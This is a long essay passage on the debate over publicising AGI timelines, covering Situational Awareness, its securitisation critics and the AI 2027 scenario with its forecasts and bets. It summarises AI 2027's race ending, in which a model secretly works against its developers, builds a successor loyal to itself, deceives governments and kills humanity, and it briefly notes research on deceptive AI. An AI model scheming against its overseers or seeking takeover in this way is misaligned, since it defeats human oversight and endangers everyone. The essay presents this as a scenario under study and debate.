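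The first premise also leaves out Bostrom's attention hazard. An actor can know that some people expect AGI soon and do nothing until somebody makes it seem urgent. How much this matters depends on how much attention AI already gets. Altman reported in *Reflections* that OpenAI's products had more than 300 million weekly users. A forum post probably couldn't add much to that attention, though an essay that cabinet ministers read might.

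Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude, its AI model, by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. The company was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted "to be the ones to kind of kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, and Amodei thought the delay had probably hurt Anthropic commercially. Holding back a product prevents a race only if everyone able to start one also holds back, and the same is true of keeping quiet about AGI.

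### Who had heard, and who believed it

By early 2023 the second premise was nearly true of the leading American companies, but it was less true of others. Lockwood's list includes a statement by the chief executive of Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, that AGI was more than ten years away. If he meant it, at least one capable company could still have learned something new from a persuasive case for an earlier date.

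Many people outside the industry had heard the predictions and did not believe them. A reader of Toner's essay objected that long timelines had become short only among the people Toner knew in technology circles. Two months earlier, the reader wrote, someone had asked a room of leading computational physicists whether AI could soon take their jobs. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader thought that either the physicists might not know the latest AI or the technologists might be underestimating physics.

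Officials also received mixed signals. In January 2025, OpenAI employees posted teasers that some enthusiasts took to mean the company had already built AGI. Two weeks after *Reflections*, Altman told these enthusiasts to cut their expectations "100x", Fortune (2025) reported. A civil servant following the story that month could reasonably have dismissed the whole subject as publicity.

A year later Amodei complained that many American policymakers still seemed to think there was nothing to worry about, and that some denied AI posed any risks. He described his January 2026 essay as a possibly futile attempt "to jolt people awake". He said AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were by then driving many political decisions. This is close to what Karnofsky had predicted. Governments had learned enough about AI to want it but had not accepted the reasons for caution.

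By the autumn of 2026 the American government, at least, had begun to use the term "superintelligence". In his November essay Amodei cited a White House Accord on Super Intelligence and an American hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But people deciding whether to speak between 2023 and 2025 could not assume that ministers and generals already believed what Altman and Amodei were telling them.

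That gap can support either side. A general who has dismissed the companies' predictions might hear a convincing one and start the kind of project that the quiet people feared. But the general was going to hear about AGI from somebody. In his statement on the Paris summit, Amodei listed three things that governments needed to address, with the need for democracies to lead in AI first and the security risks, including loss of control, second. That is a reasonable order for someone who fears authoritarian states, but it resembles Karnofsky's competition frame. If the people most worried about a race stayed silent, officials would mostly get their AGI timelines from people who also had reasons to hurry.

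### A date is not a recipe

The company leaders had given dates for AGI, but they had not told anybody how to build it. Even Altman, who claimed to know how, did not describe the method. Amodei did give a general reason for expecting progress, that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks, but the industry had known this for years.

People could talk about dates and still keep quiet about methods. Employees of Conjecture, a London alignment company, tried this in February 2023 with a forum post called "AGI in sight". They wrote that there was a significant probability of AGI in less than five years, and that they could think of no remaining obstacle that would take companies more than six months to overcome once they tried. They let readers who disagreed comment that obstacles remained, but asked them not to name the obstacles, presumably because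 they feared that a list would show companies what to work on next.

"Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" was much more open about its tactics. It told readers to ask people at AI companies whether they supported racing towards AGI and what their alignment plan was, and to pass on the answers. "Silence benefits people who lie or mislead in private", it said. It also warned readers to treat it as biased, because Conjecture, its authors' company, could be seen as a competitor of those companies.

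The request for secrecy made the central claim impossible to check. One reader offered to bet that ten authors from the leading machine-learning conferences could name more than ten well-defined obstacles, but honoured the request and named none. Another, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, knew of one obstacle and at first withheld it. This reader later named it as the "agency overhang", a term from someone else's post on how language models could be made to act more independently, and saw no point in secrecy because that post was public. A third ignored the spirit of the request, sketched a system in which an AI would design better AI systems and test them on a large set of tasks, and listed what building it would take.

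Nothing suggests that any company learned anything from this thread. The secrecy probably prevented very little, because the people able to remove the obstacles were specialists who already worked on them. But it kept sceptics and believers from arguing about the evidence. Conjecture's readers were in much the same position as the critics of 2019, although the post pointed to public systems as evidence of progress. The forecast has held up better than many readers expected. Brockman announced the "AGI era" three and a half years later, within the five-year window, and Hassabis's estimate falls only just outside it.

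The case for technical secrecy does not depend on who has predicted AGI. A new training method can help a company that is already convinced, and may help it more than any forecast. Soares made this distinction in his comments to Altman. He did not want to hide the gamble, but he favoured developers openly announcing that they were doing their AGI research in private. A person could accept the argument about dates and still have good reason not to publish a promising idea for building stronger AI.

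### Speakers with nothing to sell

Amodei foresaw that people would distrust him. He wrote in October 2024 that companies praising AI's benefits "can come off like propagandists", and two years later that Anthropic's warnings about the risks had brought accusations of hype. Scott Alexander explained part of the distrust in a 2023 response on Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing a wonderful statement on climate change, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might appreciate the statement and still notice that the company plans to carry on as usual for now.

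The suspicion was still there in September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Although he was willing to suppose that Amodei was sincere, he did not want the companies to police themselves.

An independent researcher has no company to promote, so hearing one say that AGI may arrive by 2030 gives a listener who had dismissed Altman a reason to reconsider, even if both make the same prediction. This is the best answer to Soares's doubt that spreading the news would achieve anything, because people can easily find information and still not believe it.

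Independence is not always an advantage, though. Company leaders see unreleased models and watch progress from the inside, and Amodei used that experience as evidence in a January 2026 essay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei was writing for people who knew the basics and were "willing to listen given the source". Some ministers would trust a chief executive over a worried researcher they had never heard of.

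If independent speakers are more credible, then by the reasoning of those who stayed quiet, they are also more dangerous. An investor who discounted Altman's predictions as salesmanship might put money into AI after hearing the same date from somebody with nothing to gain. Credibility alone therefore can't show that speaking out would do little harm and add some warning, because a trusted speaker makes both the danger and the potential rewards easier to believe. How listeners respond depends heavily on how well the speaker explains the danger and what the speaker recommends doing about it.

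## Why was Situational Awareness published, and what did AI safety researchers object to?

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long warning that AGI was near. He took the risk of losing control of superintelligence seriously, but his main recommendation was that the United States should build it first.

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated in 2021, at nineteen, at the top of his class. At OpenAI he worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. By his account, OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety research document. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that OpenAI regarded this as leaking sensitive information.

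Leopold Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside *Situational Awareness* (2024). He said in the essay that he drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, reported that the essay was 50,000 words and 165 pages long, and warned that it relied on a lot of speculation and projection.

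### From trend lines to a government project

The forecast starts from a calculation in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner measured progress in tenfold increases in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as one tenfold increase. He estimated that computing power and efficiency had each been growing by about half a power of ten, or roughly threefold, every year. He added a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing simple obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has.

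| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | After GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 3.5 to 4 powers of ten | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| More efficient methods | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Both together | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to something like a remote employee |

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of the same size to produce models that could outperform people with PhDs. His best guess was a hundred-thousandfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. That guess relies on the higher of his two estimates for computing power, which would require a training cluster costing more than $100 billion. The yearly growth rates he started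 from would give only a ten-thousandfold increase in four years.

Aschenbrenner considered "unhobbling", or removing the limits on how models use their abilities, as important as scale. The chatbots of 2024 could think about a problem only for the equivalent of a few minutes. He expected developers to teach them to plan and correct their mistakes over the equivalent of months, and to use a computer as an office worker does. By AGI he meant a system that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought it "strikingly plausible" by 2027 but acknowledged large uncertainty, partly because companies were running out of internet text to train on and progress could stall if they found no way around that.

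The next step in his argument required AI to automate only one job, AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he calculated that by 2027 the leading companies would own enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon at more than ten times human speed. This would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. He expected a million times more research effort to speed up progress only tenfold, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited number of computers for their experiments. That would still fit a decade of improvements in method into a year. Because the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, he expected the speed-up in about 2028 and superintelligence at the end of the decade.

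Aschenbrenner credited a friend, James Bradbury, with perhaps the most compelling counterargument to the claim that extra researchers greatly speed up progress. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they add little to the progress of the leading companies.

In a later section of the essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps only months, would let a country disable even its rival's nuclear weapons. He also thought China could compete because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal American AI methods.

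He also argued that a lead would make AI safer. He thought controlling superintelligence was an unsolved technical problem that people could solve with enough time. A country would dare to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. Once its victory was certain, the United States could offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted limits on dangerous uses.

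In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this would probably look more like a defence contract than nationalisation, with the companies merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. One of his reasons was that no private chief executive should command the most powerful weapon ever built. He insisted that he was mainly describing what would happen, but in the same chapter he called a government project the only sane option and argued that if it was coming anyway, it had better come early.

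### Why he did not keep quiet

Aschenbrenner believed that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was about to happen. The title is a military term for knowing one's surroundings well enough to act. In late February 2020, he had seen that Covid-19 was spreading exponentially while almost nobody took it seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. He expected the government to respond to AGI just as forcefully and just as late, though it would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and prepare its officials. By this reasoning, a public alarm could give it that time.

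Leopold Aschenbrenner had once opposed heavy government involvement in AGI, as he did in most industries, but changed his mind after he joined an AI company and saw how it worked. In *Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter, he wrote that his scariest realisation was that no "crack team" was coming to handle the problem. Although he was sure he had got important parts of the story wrong, he laid out the single scenario he considered most likely because he thought it was important to be concrete, and because he could now picture how people would build AGI, which had been abstract to him a few years before.

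Aschenbrenner's most urgent reason for publishing was the risk of theft. He argued in *Lock Down the Labs* that within 12 to 24 months American companies would develop the methods that make AGI possible and promptly leak them to China. Google DeepMind, which he thought perhaps the most secure of them, admitted to being at level 0 on a security scale that ran to 4. He cited the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 pressed a furious Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. A German physicist then mismeasured graphite, had no published figure to check his result against, and steered the German bomb project towards heavy water and failure.

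Aschenbrenner spoke openly about when he expected AGI, but he wanted much stricter secrecy about technical methods than MIRI had imposed on itself in 2018, including security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and data centres cut off from the internet. Yet he also named the approaches he expected to succeed, such as training on synthetic data and letting models think for longer. He said the laboratories were already working hard on them, and he left out the details needed to put them into practice.

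Aschenbrenner also knew the arguments for caution. He thanked Karnofsky for formative discussions, and Grace had thanked him in her essay on slowing AI down. Karnofsky had surrounded his dates with cautions, Yudkowsky had given no year, and Kokotajlo had left out his ending, but Aschenbrenner gave both dates and an ending. He also deliberately framed AI as a competition. He addressed people who think about national security, the audience Karnofsky had most feared would hear "AI is dangerous" as "AI is a weapon", and told them that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon humans had ever built.

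*Situational Awareness* is hard to defend on the grounds that there was nothing left to hide. Aschenbrenner called it a "saving grace" that the Chinese government was probably not yet fully convinced about AGI, and so had not made stealing it a top priority. A public document explaining that superintelligence would decide wars could help convince it. He evidently thought the essay would make little difference, since rising revenues and trillion-dollar companies would alert Beijing anyway. He may have been right, but to alert Washington first he accepted the risk that reticent people had worried about. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a government project might work, credits him with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence into the mainstream.

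### Can a forecast help to cause a race?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made the most developed objection in July 2024, arguing that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the contest he claimed only to describe.

The argument rests on securitisation, a concept Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually their nation. If the audience agrees, it will accept measures it would normally refuse, as people accepted orders to stay at home during the pandemic. The number of deaths does not determine which dangers are treated this way. The forum writer pointed out that a country would seem insane if it bombed its neighbour's coal plant because the smoke killed ten of its citizens a year, but few would be surprised if it bombed a launch site after a missile had killed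 five people.

In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears studied ten attempts to persuade states that something threatened all of humanity. The subjects included the international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, climate change and AI. In each case, the view that everyone was at risk and should accept limits together competed with the view that the nation was at risk and should get ahead of its rivals. Sears found that when the great powers adopted the national view, efforts to remove the danger usually failed. The efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons partly succeeded.

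The forum writer counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". Of its 7 uses of "existential", 3 referred to the race with China and only 1 clearly meant a risk to humanity from AGI. The writer also used Aschenbrenner's cost figures to argue that the essay could shorten the timeline it forecasts. If AGI needs a vast government programme, and governments will pay for one only once they see AGI as a matter of national survival, then persuading them of this brings AGI closer.

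Sears's cases show that one danger can be understood in both ways and that the humane version sometimes wins, but not that the choice of words decides which version wins. Countries may talk about national survival because they are already rivals, and the rivalry itself may defeat cooperation. The forum writer's main example, the Baruch Plan of 1946, supports this reading. The plan would have put atomic energy under international control. It failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs, which better language would not have changed. The successes were also easier in one respect, because limits on the spread of nuclear weapons suited the countries that already had them, whereas a limit on superintelligence would bind the countries closest to building it.

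Sears's definition of failure already includes not reducing the danger, and the writer had used this to call national framing dangerous "definitionally". A commenter replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. The writer conceded that the sentence was badly worded and the definition slippery, and relied instead on the cases themselves, three of which Sears had studied in detail. After reading the post, the commenter also did not understand why states would treat AI as a common threat, given how unlike other technologies it is.

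Sears's ten cases also included AI before Aschenbrenner published, and the forum writer agreed that states already tended to see AI as a means of national supremacy. So the essay cannot have started the rivalry. At most, it strengthened a view already common in Washington and gave it a timeline and the authority of a former OpenAI employee.

### Pauses, treaties and the value of a lead

Aschenbrenner used "doomers" for people who put the odds of disaster at 99% and wanted to pause AI indefinitely, and he wrote that their ideas were "clearly not the way". The forum writer thought his reasoning was circular: he rejected a pause because the United States had to win, and he argued for racing to win partly because a pause would fail.

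The complaint is fair to that passage but not to the whole essay, because Aschenbrenner did argue against an arms-control treaty. He reasoned that if a few months' lead would be decisive, each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was cheating. He argued that the arms treaties of the 1980s held because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained them little. In his view, a treaty that left every country without the technology, at a time of rapid technical change, would fail as soon as one country started a secret crash programme. He also doubted that governments, having done so badly on climate change, would do better on AI.

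The forum writer drew the opposite lesson from similar premises. A country that expects its rival to become able to disarm it may strike first, so both have reason to agree that neither will build superintelligence. Nobody would have to give it up, because nobody has it yet. The need to surrender an existing weapon had defeated the Baruch Plan after only about a year of negotiations. Aschenbrenner also recognized the danger of war and wrote that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", but he took it as a reason to hurry.

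Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about whether the parties to a treaty could monitor each other. His largest cluster would need 100 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide from satellites. But he also expected methods to become a hundred times more efficient every four years, so a secret project could be steadily smaller. A treaty on computing power therefore looks more practical in the first years than later. A sympathetic reviewer on LessWrong raised a similar difficulty for a pause, concluding from Aschenbrenner's figures for methods and unhobbling that simple versions would slow progress by only about a third.

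This reviewer also found what looks like the weakest point in Aschenbrenner's plan. Its benefits all depend on a comfortable American lead, which his other chapters suggest will not exist. He expected companies to tighten security too late to keep their best methods from China, and he expected China to be able to build more power stations and data centres. He also thought China might invade Taiwan, the main source of American chips, just as AGI arrived. The reviewer doubted that China could make up for its worse chips, which would help Aschenbrenner's plan but weaken his case for alarm. The reviewer found no evidence for or against the claim that China would be less careful than the United States. After reading the essay, the reviewer thought Aschenbrenner was overconfident but "well over half right", and raised their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from 12% to 15%, mainly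 because a close race now seemed more likely.

Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States would use part of its lead to work on safety. The forum writer answered that even a real lead might be wasted, because states in a race often do not notice that they are winning. Examples include the false alarm over the "missile gap" and the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb programme had failed. Scientists who wanted limits on the bomb lost influence once the security establishment controlled it. A government that had spent trillions of dollars because its survival was at stake would need an unusual reason to decide that it could wait.

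In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, a student of international relations wrote a critique of what Aschenbrenner had called "AGI realism". The student argued that technical superiority seldom decides wars, because countries usually fight with limited aims and resources. The United States, for example, spent $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan and still left the Taliban in power. The student added that dominance can push other countries to join forces against the leader. The student did not want the United States to stop building advanced AI, but thought governments should treat specific things, such as the free release of dangerous models, as security threats and leave the rest of AI progress alone.

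Aschenbrenner claimed that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and he hoped the United States would then enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. Afghanistan is a better test of that hope than of the claim, since enforcing rules on other countries resembles an occupation more than a tank battle, and nobody in Afghanistan was trying to disarm a nuclear power.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* raises a narrower objection. It accepts that enough investment would produce AI able to do all cognitive jobs, and that such AI would be essential to military competition, but denies that the government would therefore take over the research. On present evidence, Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government takeover was the right one to doubt. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of *Situational Awareness*, finds his forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing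 and energy than on what governments would do. It also points out that his plan assumes AI will remain controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for that assumption.

### The objection to the tone

Some people who accepted the forecast disliked how Aschenbrenner had written it. One commenter agreed with much of the analysis, and was already planning around something like it, but had a "pretty strong allergic reaction" to the rest. The commenter thought the essay's message was that a small circle of the smartest people believed this, that readers who joined them could still get rich, and that the outcome was inevitable anyway. Aschenbrenner ended the chapter on the government project by promising to see his friends "in the desert", like the physicists at Los Alamos. The commenter also suspected that Aschenbrenner's friends had coordinated their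 praise on the day the essay came out. All this suggested an attempt to make a story come true by getting people to believe it.

The same commenter thought the community had changed. In its early days, the commenter recalled, people would have denounced a piece like this for violating norms of reasoning and cooperation, and if somebody had published it in 2016, the organisers of effective altruism conferences would plausibly have withdrawn the author's invitations to speak in 2017. The commenter cited no example and asked others who had been around to say if they remembered it differently. Still, the recollection fits the accounts of 2019, when researchers with short timelines would barely discuss their reasons.

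Someone answered that these were factual claims, and that critics should show they were false instead of complaining about the mood. The commenter replied by imagining a trading firm where a worried customer keeps asking how the firm manages its money, and the salesman keeps answering that his team is brilliant or that the customer will be a millionaire. Those answers might all be true, but the customer would still learn nothing about the risk.

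This reply is persuasive about some passages. The phrase "the smartest people I have ever met" is not evidence that AGI will arrive in 2027, and a reader who disagrees may feel excluded rather than answered. But the chapters on computing power, bottlenecks and chip supplies contain dozens of figures that a sceptic can check, far more than the quiet forecasters of 2019 offered.

Another critic, who saw no evidence that AGI was coming soon, compared the essay to political propaganda. The critic thought its talk of a sleeping world and an enlightened few resembled a conspiracy theory and would make outsiders dismiss AI safety. The critic also objected that AI research could not be both easy enough to automate and so difficult that only Americans could do it. The worry about outsiders was reasonable, but the doubt about near-term AGI looks less justified now. By 2026 OpenAI's president was saying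 that the company had reached AGI, and *How Did Leopold Do* (2026), a scorecard published that March, found that Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was forecasting somewhat faster growth in AI revenue than had occurred.

### The fund

Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in people believing him. He launched his AGI fund together with the essay, and wrote in the closing chapter that he had gone "all-in" on shares in the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, with borrowed money. He announced the series on his blog in investor's terms, writing that "virtually nobody is pricing in" what was coming. Readers who agreed would buy the kind of assets such a fund holds, and the government, if persuaded, would help build the data centres and power stations he said the country needed.

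The old complaint that predicting AGI attracts money applies more strongly to an investment fund. But Aschenbrenner bet on Nvidia more than a year before the essay, so he evidently believed the forecast before he could profit from publishing it. Having his own money on the forecast still gave him reasons to ignore signs that it was wrong. The fund has no obvious bearing on his most contested claims, such as that a treaty with China is "fanciful". Readers can check his figures on chips without trusting him, but they have to rely much more on his judgement about what the Chinese government will do.

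### Why some readers agreed

Aschenbrenner's supporters mostly thought that the alternatives were worse. One reader finished the essay convinced that a national security approach was the most likely to succeed, because a country far enough ahead would not need difficult agreements or a war. The July critique left this reader "a little chastened". The reader still thought that Aschenbrenner believed alignment was solvable, perhaps in months, given a sufficient lead, and that this was his real disagreement with the pessimists. A two-year lead is plenty if alignment takes six months, but no lead he described would be long enough if nobody knows how to do it.

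A second reader thought Aschenbrenner was probably right about the best course but wrong to present it as the only conclusion an informed person could reach. The reader said Aschenbrenner had hardly considered treating AGI as a threat to humanity, which might allow cooperation with China. The reader, who had thought about the question for many hours, added that neither side had shown its conclusion to be inevitable.

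The reviewer who had found the gap in his plan put the chance of something like a Manhattan Project at 50% or more. The reviewer was unhappy about military involvement but preferred that it begin early, reasoning that officials with time to prepare would make saner decisions than those who arrived in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

The commenter who had objected to the word "definitionally" was moving towards Aschenbrenner's position for political reasons. In the summer of 2024 Donald Trump seemed likely to return to office, with JD Vance as his running mate. The commenter believed that Vance regarded AI safety as a left-wing cause, and that national security officials might be the only people worried about AI whom Republicans would listen to. The commenter wanted to reach those officials without asking for a Manhattan Project, but admitted that reaching them would more or less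 inevitably lead to one.

The July critic shared the pessimism about a second Trump administration but did not see why it should lead anyone to endorse a policy with such a poor record. The critic said that Republicans care about things besides national security, and that governments could protect model weights and improve cybersecurity through ordinary politics. The commenter asked what the alternative was if states would neither unite against a common threat nor agree to a pause.

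## Why did the AI 2027 authors publish a scenario with a year on it?

Ten months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of superhuman AI by 2027. In the version his team thought more likely, the race that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win ends with everyone dead. Kokotajlo had worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how a race for AGI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His 2021 essay had stopped in 2026, before the ending he had in mind, and he founded the AI Futures Project to write what Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, called "the promised sequel".

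*AI 2027* went online on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and that they wanted to fill the gap. The other authors were Thomas Larsen, who had founded a group that advised policymakers on AI; Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Larsen joined about six months later, and Dean forecast computing power and security. Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging, and Lifland thought this contributed greatly to their success.

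### A history of 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It covers 2025 and 2026 in periods of several months, then goes through 2027 month by month.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain improves its training methods 50% faster than it could without AI assistants |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the company's best model |
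| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder", as good as the best engineer at any AI company, but much faster and cheaper |
| June 2027 | AI speeds up the search for better methods tenfold |
| September 2027 | Researchers find signs that Agent-4, now better than any human at AI research, is working against them |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells *The New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down |

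In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain carry on because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The American and Chinese governments hand more and more decisions to their AI systems, which strike a sham peace deal and build a robot economy. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills them with a biological weapon.

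In the slowdown ending, the committee goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and outside researchers help to successfully align the models that follow. AI Futures Project's *Summary* calls the result a committee takeover, since the superintelligence obeys a handful of officials and executives, who happen to use it mostly well.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, many times. *AI 2027* reports about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players took the roles of governments and companies, and comments from more than 100 people. The authors finished the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They added a second ending because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome starting from roughly the same premises.

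Five forecasts support the story, covering computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after AI automates coding, the goals AI might develop, and security against theft. The timelines forecast shows how sensitive the date was to one assumption. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the longest tasks it can usually complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025 the forecasters' starting model could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated that this horizon was doubling every four and a half months. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast but not on the story, guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of work, which is about a thousand times longer, or ten doublings.

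- If every doubling takes four and a half months, ten of them take 45 months, and the superhuman coder arrives around the end of 2028.
- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten of them take about 29 months, and it arrives in the summer of 2027.

Jurkovic gave the accelerating version a 40% chance, and Lifland gave it 45%. The full model also accounted for AI helping with AI research, which makes the date even earlier.

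### Why tell a story at all

Much of the writing about AI risk before 2025 consisted of general arguments that AI might take over. Lifland thought almost nobody had worked out, step by step, what that would look like. He also had the public in mind, since a danger feels more real to people in a story, and they are more likely to read a story to the end.

The authors also hoped that writing the whole story would improve their own thinking. To describe August 2027, they had to decide what the president and Beijing each know and what each would do about it. Their best example is the happy ending. For a while they tried to write one that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but they could not make the politics believable. If alignment needs years, somebody has to persuade the American and Chinese governments to wait that long, and nothing the authors tried made that seem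 realistic. Others may not share their sense of what governments will do, but writing a dated story made them face a problem that a general argument for slowing down can leave out.

A concrete story also gives critics something specific to disagree with. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 does nothing when the committee moves against it, since it handles the company's cybersecurity and could presumably see what was coming. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, and said that anyone who doubted this could find the slowdown ending less plausible. Steve Newman noted that the authors thought the last stretch to superintelligence would take people about a hundred years without AI, but the story fits it into roughly one. He argued that a single step that AI cannot speed up would ruin the schedule. The authors endorsed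 a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that by then the AI would be better than the best humans at every step, leaving a shortage of computing power as the only serious bottleneck.

These disagreements are more useful than any the critics of 2019 could have had with forecasters who kept their reasons private. The authors also hoped for rival scenarios and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. Lifland was disappointed with the few that arrived.

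The last reason was that other people could check the predictions. The authors wanted to make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right", and they asked sceptics to bet against them. In a blog post a few weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project announced the first two bets:

- Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI will not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028.
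- Jan Kulveit bet that the new story will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's essay of 2021. If it turns out at least as accurate by April 2028, the team wins $800. If not, Kulveit wins $100.

At those odds, the team should expect to profit from the second bet if its chance of winning is better than one in nine. The member who announced the bet joked that accepting it was "criminal" and amounted to giving Kulveit money, so at least one of the authors doubted that the sequel would do as well as the original. The first bet makes sense only for somebody who thinks there is at least a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo did think so, but Lifland's median forecast was 2030. The team has already scored its early predictions, and judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

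Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. The authors had to give Agent-4 some particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled thinking that the ones they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The story's most memorable event is the AI killing everyone, but Lifland thought this was less than 50% likely even if a misaligned AI took over, since keeping people alive would require so little of it. Many of his co-authors were close to 50%.

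### Why 2027, if they expected it later?

The scenario is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the project began. By the time the story was finished, his median had moved to 2028. In a reply preserved under *Comments on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the team kept the date because they had already spent more than a year on the project, rewriting every month would have been a lot of work, and 2027 seemed about as defensible as 2028.

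Kokotajlo explained how the team chose the title in the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2025 post about past forecasts. The team had voted on a list of names, and his first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after the 2021 essay. His second was "Crunchtime 2027", and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", though the web address proposed for it also contained the year. After discussion, he was convinced that the title should be short and include the number 27. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027".

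When Yudkowsky saw the title *AI 2027* in April, he concluded that the authors were sacrificing their credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. He did not tell them because he expected it to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that they had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Others defended the title, saying that no alternative would have attracted as much attention and that nobody would mind the year if AI had plainly transformed the world by 2027.

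The dispute turns on the difference between a mode and a median. Here are invented figures for one forecaster's view of when a superhuman coder will arrive:

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 9% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 73% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 88% |
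| After 2050, or never | 12% | 100% |

Here the mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030, the median. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is an 80% chance that the coder will not arrive by the end of that year. Renaming the story "AI 2030" would name it after a year with a 9% chance. The forecast also makes 2027 only slightly more likely than 2028, which is roughly what Lifland meant by calling the two years equally defensible.

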